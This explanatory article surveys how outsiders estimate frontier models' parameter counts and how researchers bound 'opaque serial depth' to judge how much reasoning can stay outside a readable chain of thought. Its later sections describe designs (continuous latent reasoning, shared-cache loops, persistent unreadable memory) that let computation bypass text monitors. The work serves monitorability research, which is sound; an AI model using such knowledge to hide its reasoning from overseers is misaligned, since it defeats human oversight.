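# Measuring the complexity of frontier neural networks and checking it from outside

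## What the complexity of a neural network can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets the parameters, and the developer then stores them and runs the network for users. The complexity of a network can mean how many parameters it has, how long a chain of computation it can carry out, or how intricate a function it has learned. A researcher may use these measures to find out whether one model beats another because it was trained better or just because it is bigger. A regulator may need them to decide whether a rule applies, and someone who monitors a model's written reasoning needs them to estimate how much reasoning could go unwritten. For the most capable ("frontier") models, usually only the company that built the model has these figures, so outsiders (anyone who does not work there) have to estimate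 or check them from a distance.

Outsiders' estimates of a model's parameter count can differ a lot. In April 2026, Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. A re-analysis of the same data, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, gave about 1.5 trillion, less than a sixth of that. Parameter count is still the easiest of the quantities to measure, because it has one right answer, which OpenAI's engineers could look up. Computational depth and learned structure are harder because people first have to agree on what to count.

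### How a transformer language model works

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension and is typically several thousand in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each usually made of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes a score against each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in the earlier tokens' information in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a table of parameters, sets negative results to zero (or does something similar),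 and multiplies by a second table. Both blocks add their result to the list instead of replacing it.

After the last layer, the network computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The log-probability of the first token is the natural logarithm of 0.844, about −0.17. Some services report log-probabilities along with the text.

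A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only after the model writes it out as a token. For this reason, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat the chain of thought, the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer, as the bottleneck through which any sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer must pass.

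A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward block, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 1 billion each, and the router picks four experts per token. The model stores 74 billion parameters (the total) but uses only 14 billion on any one token (the active parameters). *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two OpenAI models with this design. A size quoted for an MoE model is ambiguous unless it is labeled as total or active parameters.

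### Size, depth and structure

The size of a neural network is its number of parameters. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting to know it. Without knowing a model's size, nobody can tell whether its advantage comes from a better algorithm, better data or scale. Size also tightly constrains the memory and computation needed to serve the model, and therefore the model's price and speed.

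Depth is the length of the longest chain of computation in which each step has to wait for the one before. Counting layers gives a rough idea of depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it is unclear what should count as a layer. A normalisation step might or might not be one, and an attention layer arguably does more in sequence than a matrix multiplication. They instead use circuit depth, from complexity theory, which is the number of steps on the longest path when the function is built from simple operations in the way that makes that path shortest. They use the term opaque serial depth for the circuit depth of the computation between two points that people can read, such as two successive tokens.

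The third kind of measure concerns functional structure, meaning how simple the learned function is and what parts it has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, in effect treating numbers as rotations, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Counting the network's parameters or layers would not have revealed this. The parts of a learned algorithm also do not correspond neatly to the parts of the design. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of pattern, so an analyst has to find a sensible way to divide the network up, then guess what each piece does and test the guess.

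These measures can give completely different results. One example uses a ring of 40 cells, each on or off, that are updated by a rule called Rule 110. A cell is on at the next tick if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on. The task is to give the pattern after 1,000 ticks.

One machine for the job is a lookup table. There are 2^40 starting patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and each needs a 40-bit answer, so the table holds about 44 trillion bits. Another machine is a tiny network. Write l, c and r for the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The new state is

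max(0, c + r) − max(0, c + r − 1) − max(0, l + c + r − 2).

As a network, this takes 15 parameters: nine input weights (two of them zero), three offsets and three output weights. Every cell uses the same 15 at every tick. Each tick takes about seven simple operations in sequence, counting a sum of three or four numbers as two, so 1,000 ticks take about 7,000. The table is far shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a table can compute any function of n inputs at a depth of about n, here 40, if its size can grow exponentially with n. Their definition therefore allows only constructions whose size is at most polynomial in the parameter count, because otherwise a large enough table could make very long computations look shallow.

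The table and the network give the same answer to every question, although the table is trillions of times larger and the network, as built, is more than a hundred times deeper. The table's entries are also independent, so someone could change one without affecting the rest. The network has a single rule, and changing it would affect almost every answer.

The same thing happens in language models on a much smaller scale. Feeding a network's internal state back into itself (recurrence) increases its possible depth without adding parameters. Mixture-of-experts designs add stored parameters, but calculations by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that they are probably shallower than dense models.

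### Design, weights and behaviour

The information an outsider needs to check a figure depends on what the figure describes. The parameter count is a property of the design, so anyone with a full description of the architecture can calculate it before training starts. Functional structure is a property of the trained weights, since two networks of the same design and size may learn quite different algorithms if they are trained on different data. Behaviour is what the model returns in response to text, and in the ring-of-cells example it carried no information about size or depth.

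Depth is formally a property of the function that a particular set of weights computes. But finding the shallowest construction for that function is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds that they derive from the network's design.

An outsider can infer a model's design from its behaviour only by assuming how the two are related. Nikolić infers size from how well a model continues famous texts, and he states his assumption that size affects this more than training length, architecture or later tuning. He writes that if training length varied more between models than size did, his index would track training length. The assumption may well be right for most current models, but it is a claim about how companies build them, and a tester who sees only text cannot confirm it for the model under test.

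Outsiders come with very different kinds of access.

| Access | What the outsider has | What it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Answers to chosen prompts | Behaviour; size by inference |
| Log-probabilities | Numerical scores for some possible next tokens | Behaviour in finer detail; some traces of the design, such as the hidden dimension |
| Timing and price | Tokens per second, price per million tokens | Mostly active parameters, given assumptions about hardware and profit margin |
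| Documents | Model cards, technical reports, filings that a law may require | The design, if the developer's account is true |
| Weights and code on site | The parameter files and the program that runs them | Size by counting, bounds on depth, functional structure |

Nikolić works at the first level and notes that it excludes weights, token probabilities, internal activity, a description of the architecture, and training data. People don't always gain these levels of access in order. Any paying customer has text, timing and price together. A regulator might have extensive documents but no access to the weights. Anyone with enough disk space can download the parameters of an open-weight model and have most of what the last row describes. The public can use a closed model only through the developer's service, which provides the first four rows at best.

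### Which developers publish sizes

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, in 2020. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), its technical report on GPT-4 three years later left out the parameter count, architecture, hardware, training compute and dataset construction. Most leading developers of closed models now do the same. Li writes that closed frontier labs do not disclose parameter counts. Nikolić, who tested 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, says the total parameter count is "almost always kept secret".

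The broadest survey is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself. A zero does not show whether a company had published its model's size, because the relevant indicator combines size with architecture, components and the kinds of input and output. The scores are also becoming outdated, because newer flagships have replaced the models scored. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists those models, which include OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3.

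OpenAI's newer documents show no sign of a change. The first ten chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) run from a safety overview to the company's preparedness tests. Data and training get about a page, and no chapter covers architecture or size. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) opens similarly, and the section headings of the launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cover office work, coding, security, safety and price. The text could still include a number under one of these headings, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI would be.

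The situation is similar for the other closed models of that month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) uses the vendors' own pages to tabulate the dates, identifiers and prices of eight releases, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three of Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. It gives no sizes. All eight are available only through the vendors' services, so even if a company stated a figure, nobody outside could count the parameters to confirm it.

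Open-weight releases are the exception, and some of them come from the same companies. OpenAI put rounded sizes in the names of its gpt-oss models. Mistral, which scored nothing for its Medium 3, released the weights of the 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The Chinese company Moonshot has also released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), and DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Whether a model's size is public depends more on how the company releases that model than on which company it is.

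xAI is an odd case. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, quotes its chief executive as stating in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 has 6 trillion. That is a disclosure of a sort. But the quoted remark does not specify total or active parameters, and it gives an outsider nothing to check the number against.

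The public lacks exact parameter counts for the leading models but has them for models slightly behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, were all closed and the next four were open. Anyone who estimates a closed model's size from its answers has to calibrate on these slightly weaker open models.

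## Counting parameters

A parameter count is the sum of the sizes of a network's tables of numbers. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, use this formula for models built like Meta's open-weight Llama series:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2k + 3f)d² + (2L + 1)d

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, d is the hidden dimension and L is the number of layers. The ratios k and f describe the attention and feed-forward blocks.

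The term 2Vd covers two embedding tables, one for looking up each input token's list of numbers and one for computing the final scores.

An attention block has four tables. It multiplies each token's list by a query table and a key table, then computes the score between two tokens from one's query list and the other's key list. A value table produces the information that the block mixes in, and an output table converts the mixture back to the main list's format. The query and output tables are each d by d. The block works in parallel units called heads, and in many newer models several query heads share one key head and one value head, which makes the key and value tables smaller. If k is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, the four tables have (2 + 2k)d² parameters.

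The feed-forward block of a Llama-style model has three tables instead of the usual two. Two of them each expand the token's list from length d to length fd. The block passes one result through a smooth curve and multiplies it by the other, number by number, and the third table shrinks the product back to length d. The three tables contain 3fd² parameters in total. The small term (2L + 1)d comes from normalisation, which rescales the list before each block and once at the end, using d adjustable scale factors each time.

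Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers. Its f is 3.5, and its k is 1/4 because four query heads share each key-value head.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding tables | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
| Attention | 32 × 2.5 × 4,096² | 1,342,177,280 |
| Feed-forward | 32 × 10.5 × 4,096² | 5,637,144,576 |
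| Normalisation | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

Attention and feed-forward together come to 6.98 billion of the 8.03 billion. The feed-forward blocks alone have 70% of all the parameters.

When the inputs have to be guessed, the estimate is most sensitive to the hidden dimension, d. If d is 10% too high and the ratios stay the same, the total for this model is about 20% too high, whereas a 10% error in the vocabulary size changes it by only 1.3%. Ellis and colleagues concede that many language models differ quite a lot from the design the formula assumes, but they expect the result to be right at least to within an order of magnitude.

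### Total and active parameters

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones, and also mentions a 1.6-billion-parameter image encoder. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory. The active count determines most of the arithmetic, at roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter per token. Large 4 therefore needs about as much memory as a dense model of the same size but does only about 5% of the arithmetic.

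Total and active parameter counts can move in opposite directions, as they have in Mistral's flagship models. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lists Mistral Large 2 as a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Large 3 had 675 billion in total and 41 billion active, according to NVIDIA. From Large 2 to Large 4, the total grew more than eightfold while the active count fell by more than half.

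There is also no standard way to count active parameters. When Mistral previewed Large 4 in October 2026, Gerke's *Large 4* reported about 49 billion active parameters, but Mistral now gives 52 billion. Mistral spent the weeks in between on reinforcement learning, which adjusts parameters and normally adds none, so the difference is more likely to come from counting or rounding than from a change in the design.

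A smaller model shows how such differences can arise. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active, or 8 billion "including embedding and output layers". vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running the model with that open-source program, gives 6.5 billion active. The highest active count is a third above the lowest.

People sometimes estimate the active count by multiplying the total by the fraction of experts in use. This leaves out whatever every token passes through. If S is the number of parameters that every token uses, and the router picks K out of E equal experts, then

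active = S + (P − S) × K/E.

Mistral Small 4 sends each token to 4 of its 128 experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. Multiplying the total parameter count by 4/128 gives 3.7 billion active parameters, well below all three published figures. The 8-billion figure implies that about 4.4 billion parameters, including the shared expert, are used for every token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues may have used the shortcut for their test-case mixture-of-experts model. They list 91.32 billion total parameters, 8 of 64 experts per token and 11.42 billion active parameters, which is an eighth of the total. But the model has a vocabulary of 151,936, a hidden dimension of 2,048 and 28 layers, so two embedding tables would add 0.62 billion parameters to S and ordinary attention (k = 1) another 0.47 billion. The active count would then be about 12.4 billion, or 8% more. With an expert width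 of 8,192, these assumptions give a total of 91.29 billion, so they are probably close. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the depth they calculated.

### Shared weights, precision and routing between models

The Llama formula assumes separate embedding tables for input and output. Some models use one table for both, which would reduce Llama 3 8B to 7.50 billion parameters. A designer can also reuse whole layers. If Llama 3 8B had 16 distinct layers and ran each twice, it would store about 4.5 billion parameters but do the same amount of arithmetic per token. By convention, a shared parameter counts once, so a count can understate how much a model computes. The ring-of-cells network, with its 15 parameters, is an extreme case.

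Precision is the number of bits that store each parameter. Models usually have about 16 bits per parameter after training, and companies often round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding changes the function slightly but not the parameter count, which makes the count harder to infer from file size. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would take up 525 GB. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 GB for the 4-bit file, or about 4.6 bits per parameter. Part of the excess probably comes from scaling factors. The 4-bit format that NVIDIA describes for Large 3 stores higher-precision scaling factors for small blocks of parameters. Files may also store some tables entirely at higher precision.

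Heavier compression makes the mismatch worse. Lautier mentions a 1-bit version of Large 4 that takes up 233 GB. Taking "1-bit" literally would give a count of 1.86 trillion parameters.

A product may also route questions between whole models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system that sends some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. Such a product has no single parameter count. Suppose a service has a 20-billion-parameter model for easy questions and a 1-trillion-parameter model for hard ones. Its operator stores 1.02 trillion parameters, but each answer comes from only one of the models. If a tester estimates size from the pooled answers to many questions, the estimate will depend on the mix of questions and may fit neither model.

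### Padding

Doubling the width of the feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 8B raises its parameter count from 8.03 billion to 13.67 billion, but need not change the network's output for any input. The new entries in the two weight matrices that expand each block's input can have any values, as long as the new entries in the matrix that shrinks the result back are zero. Every new intermediate result is then multiplied by zero and has no effect on the output.

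An inspector could easily spot extra weights that are zero, but the extra weights can also be nonzero. For example, one can copy an intermediate unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they contribute what the original did. In a mixture-of-experts model, one can add experts that the router never selects, which take up memory but add almost no time per token.

Networks with different parameter counts can compute the same function, so no set of questions and answers can rule out a larger network. At best, a model's behaviour can show that it has at least a certain number of parameters.

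Even a lower bound on the number of parameters requires a limit on how much one parameter can hold. A 16-bit parameter holds at most 16 bits, so a model that recites 16 billion random bits from memory needs at least about a billion parameters. The argument fails if the service looks the answer up in a database. Practical estimates, like the two for GPT-5.5, assume that models store far fewer facts per parameter than this limit allows. This assumption makes the estimates higher, but they aren't strict lower bounds, since a company might have found a more efficient way to store facts.

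Memory is expensive, so companies have little reason to add useless parameters to their models on purpose. But ordinary training can also leave a large model with many parameters that have little effect on its output. From outside, either kind of model answers like a smaller one.

### What the count predicts

The parameter count is a good guide to how much a model costs to run. Erdil adds that training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

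Parameter count is a much worse guide to ability, especially across years. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million to 175 billion parameters, and Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. But he writes that by December 2024, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4. If his figure for GPT-4 is right, the newer model was about 25 times smaller.

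Erdil attributes the shrinkage partly to demand. Once serving a model costs as much as training it, a company saves money by training a smaller model on more text, even though this makes training more expensive. Companies also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Being small and fast also helps when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer.

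A more recent example is Mistral Large 4, whose size stayed at about a trillion parameters. According to Lautier, the October preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks they complete by typing commands into a computer. After three weeks of reinforcement learning, it scored 41%. An outsider who knew only the parameter count could not have told the two versions apart.

Larger models still do better when other things are equal. Erdil expects the larger of two models to gain more from extra reasoning, because the smaller one might lose coherence over long texts or miss complex patterns. He thought it about 80% likely that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Outsiders can hardly check this forecast without published parameter counts.

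### Architectural complexity

Two models can have equally many parameters and arrange them very differently. Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure the arrangement. They describe a network as a set of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions) and the operations that combine them. For the core block of a design, they then report five numbers:

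- the number of operations
- the number of tensors
- arity, the most tensors that any single operation combines
- order, the most distinct dimensions that any single operation involves
- coupling-arity, the most tensors that an operation lines up along one dimension

Multiplying an m-by-n table by an n-by-p table is one operation on two tensors. Its arity is 2, its order is 3 (the dimensions are m, n and p), and its coupling-arity is 2 because both tables share n. This gives the signature for a plain fully connected layer, shown in the top row below.

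| Core block | Operations | Tensors | Arity | Order | Coupling-arity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected (1986) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Convolutional (1998, 2012) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Residual (2016) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Transformer self-attention (2017) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Vision Mamba (2024) | 27 | 45 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

These signatures don't depend on width or the number of layers. Llama 3 8B and its padded version would have the same signature, although their parameter counts differ by 5.6 billion. The signature distinguishes kinds of design, which a plain parameter count can't do, but it doesn't measure a model's size within one kind. It isn't a property of the function either, because a designer could raise it by adding an operation that does nothing.

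The numbers also depend on conventions. Engineers normally describe self-attention as a series of operations on two tensors each. Cooper and colleagues use the simplest description their framework allows, so they merge some of these into a single, mathematically equivalent operation on three tensors. Anyone comparing a new design with their table needs a description of its architecture and has to follow the same rules.

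Cooper and colleagues observe that several of these numbers first rose with a landmark design, as arity did with the transformer. This is weak evidence that complexity drives progress, because there are only eight designs, all picked in hindsight. They also generated 3,028 random designs with more complex operations and trained them to classify images. Accuracy varied widely. One design with fewer than 200,000 parameters reached 65.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, while MobileNetV2, a standard compact network with 2.5 million parameters, reached 64.3%. A better arrangement can apparently compensate for having far fewer parameters, at least on small images.

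The framework's authors acknowledge that it does not cover what a network's function is like or how training proceeds. It also doesn't settle what counts as a layer. Cooper and colleagues, for example, put their random networks at around five to seven layers.

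## Bounding computational depth from the architecture

Google counts 62 layers in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from 2025. Counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately gives 124, and adding the four normalisation steps in each layer gives 372. Circuit depth counts elementary operations, so it doesn't depend on what counts as a layer.

A circuit is a diagram of a calculation, in which wires carry numbers and gates compute new numbers from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, allow two kinds of gate:

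- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum
- any function of one number that consists of smooth (analytic) pieces, such as the exponential or the function that sets negative numbers to zero

Each gate counts as one step, and all numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't have to wait for each other can work at the same time, so a circuit with trillions of gates can still be shallow. The depth of a network is then

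depth(f) = min over C of (max over P of length(P))

Here f is the function the network computes with its weights fixed, C is any circuit that computes f and whose gate count is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, and P is any path through C.

The polynomial limit on size excludes lookup tables like the one for the ring of 40 cells. But "polynomial" describes how size grows across a family of networks, so it has no clear meaning for a single network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a fixed cap of 10^26 gates. The table for the 40-cell ring, at about 44 trillion bits, would fit under that cap. A table for a language model would exceed it, since Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 4 × 10^30 possible prompts of just six tokens.

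### From circuit depth to opaque serial depth

The forward passes that produce an answer form one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token. If each copy has a depth of 10,000, a 500-token answer could have a depth of 5 million. Most of that depth doesn't hinder someone monitoring the model, because the calculation repeatedly passes through text.

To measure opaque serial depth, an analyst marks the points in the circuit that people can read, then finds the greatest depth between consecutive marked points. In an ordinary transformer, the marked points are the prompt and every token the model writes, so the opaque serial depth equals the depth of one forward pass at the longest context the model accepts, however long the answer is.

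Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the circuit that the network's own design implies:

1. Start at a readable output and trace backwards through the operations that feed it.
2. Charge one step for an operation on one or two numbers. Charge log₂ n steps, rounded up, for a sum of n numbers, because gates can add them in pairs, then add the pairs' sums in pairs, and so on.
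3. At each operation, add its charge to the largest total among the branches that feed it.
4. End a branch when it reaches another readable point.

The largest total for any readable output is the bound.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit sets negative results to zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negatives to zero (1), which makes 2.
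- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and sets negatives to zero (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the definition, taken literally, gives this network a depth of 1. The network's output is a piecewise linear function of its single input, so it is a function of one number with smooth pieces, which one gate can compute. This argument fails for networks with many inputs, but it shows that the bound can be far above the minimum depth.

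### The Gemma 3 figures

For each layer of Gemma 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a depth of

45 + 7 log₂ D + 2 log₂ H + log₂ F + 2 log₂ T

where D is the hidden dimension, H is the length of the lists that one attention head compares, F is the width of the feed-forward block and T is the number of tokens the layer can look back over. They round each logarithm up. In the 1B model, these logarithms are 11 for D, 8 for H and 13 for F. Twenty-two of its layers look back over 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four look back over the full 32,768 tokens and take 181 each. The layers total 4,442 steps, and 48 more for handling the input and output bring the bound to 4,490.

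| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count grows about 27-fold but the bound grows only 2.6-fold, roughly in line with the number of layers.

The last column comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released, which applies the same algorithm to a model's code. It takes seconds, whereas a calculation by hand can take hours. Its results are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts. For example, it counts four steps for multiplying six pairs of numbers and adding the products, then a fifth for adding a constant. Someone working by hand would include the constant as a seventh term in the sum, which still takes three steps, for a total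 of four.

The hand-calculated bound is also looser than it needs to be. Normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer of the 1B model. Sheffield and colleagues do most of the normalisation in parallel with the matrix multiplications, so it adds little to the longest path. They also let a gate apply any function to two 32-bit values, so it can do several small operations at once. Their bound for the same model is 1,954, less than half the hand-calculated 4,490.

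A depth figure therefore means little unless readers know how it was calculated. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Sheffield and colleagues did their work, suggests in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that companies state a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using the same method for both.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give a shortcut:

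depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden dimension, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the logarithms are again rounded up. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, so its depth is about 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496.

The estimate depends mostly on the number of layers. Overestimating the hidden dimension by a factor of two would raise it by only 5%, far less than it would raise a parameter count. Padding also has little effect, since doubling the width of Llama's feed-forward blocks adds only one step per layer to the bound.

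### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, based on a comparison with Gemma 3 12B. Their calculator gave a depth figure of 4,096 for their 91-billion-parameter test model and 11,268 for Gemma.

The comparison doesn't support this well, because the models differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048, while Gemma has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 3,840. The calculation also used a sequence of 512 tokens for one model and about 128,000 for the other. Scaling Gemma's figure by the number of layers alone reduces it to about 6,600.

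Gemma also has normalisation after each block and inside attention, which a plain transformer lacks. Under the hand-calculation rules, a plain dense transformer with 28 layers, the same hidden dimension and sequence length, and a feed-forward width of 8,192 has a depth of about 3,400. Adding the calculator's usual 28% gives about 4,400, close to the 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model. Most or all of the difference in depth between Gemma and the mixture-of-experts model could therefore come from features unrelated to experts.

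Later figures from Google DeepMind point the other way, but are also flawed. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports depths of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. The mixture-of-experts code sorts tokens so that each expert can process its share as a batch, and the calculator includes this sorting in the depth. According to the paper, the sorting only improves efficiency and doesn't add to the true depth.

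In principle, a mixture-of-experts layer should be about as deep as a dense layer of similar width, because the router can run in parallel with the experts and combining the results of 64 experts takes about seven steps. A dense model may still be deeper than a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters, because designers would give it more layers. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open-weight models grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. On that trend, a dense model with 91 billion parameters would be about 1.7 times as deep as a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion total parameters and 11 billion active.

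### Recurrence, latent reasoning and memory

Other designs can change the depth by much larger factors. The table gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results on how depth grows with L layers, hidden dimension D, T tokens and K reasoning or refinement steps, ignoring constant factors. The last row applies their reasoning to diffusion models whose intermediate states people can't read.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
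| --- | --- |
| Transformer with readable tokens | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | K L (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, readable steps | One forward pass |
| Text diffusion, unreadable steps | K forward passes |

In continuous latent reasoning, a model feeds its final list of numbers straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, as Meta's experimental COCONUT does. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 such steps and nobody could read the lists, the bound would rise from 11,662 to 1,000 × 11,662, or about 11.7 million. Writing 1,000 ordinary tokens would take a similar amount of computation but leave the bound at 11,662.

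A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one token to the next, so an unreadable path can run along the whole text. For some recurrent designs, however, the minimum over circuits is much lower than this suggests. Suppose the state s changes at each token by the rule

s_t = a_t s_(t−1) + b_t

where a and b depend on the input but not on the state. Two updates in a row give

s_t = (a_t a_(t−1)) s_(t−2) + (a_t b_(t−1) + b_t)

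which is again one multiplication and one addition. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs and get through 1,024 of them in ten rounds. Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has this property. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly rate it as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even though services usually run it one token at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a related method with more expensive rounds, and it is deeper for its number of layers than most open-weight models.

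This is a strange feature of circuit depth, because a shortcut lowers a model's depth even though the running program doesn't take it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that minimising over all circuits may not match practice, and suggest that people who use the measure to make decisions might consider only "natural" or "reasonable" circuits. Deciding which circuits qualify would require expert judgement, which the definition was meant to avoid.

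Looped transformers reuse layers within a single forward pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times, so each token goes through eight layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this adds hidden computation just as ordinary extra layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning.

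How a looped model stores earlier results matters more. A normal transformer caches what each layer computed for earlier tokens, and each layer reads only its own part of the cache. If the loops share one cache, the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop computed for the previous token. An unreadable path can then run through every token, and Sheffield and colleagues note that its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

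Persistent memory extends such paths across conversations if the model stores internal activity, because each stored item can build on earlier ones indefinitely. Storing memories as text does not change the depth. An analyst could still bound the depth by counting every write to the memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the result to be too large to be reassuring.

### Deciding what people can read

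Latent reasoning multiplies the depth by 1,000 if its intermediate steps count as unreadable, and by 1 if they count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from an intermediate step alone. The other is to check whether training pushed the step to resemble human text. If it did, people can probably read the step, although training for other goals weakens this argument.

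Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and its developers have not added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. Training also must not adjust the point as though it were another internal layer. Anyone with the design and the training plan can apply this rule before training starts.

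The drawback is that the rule doesn't account for what happens to the text afterwards. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the rule still counts every token as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to detect changes in architecture.

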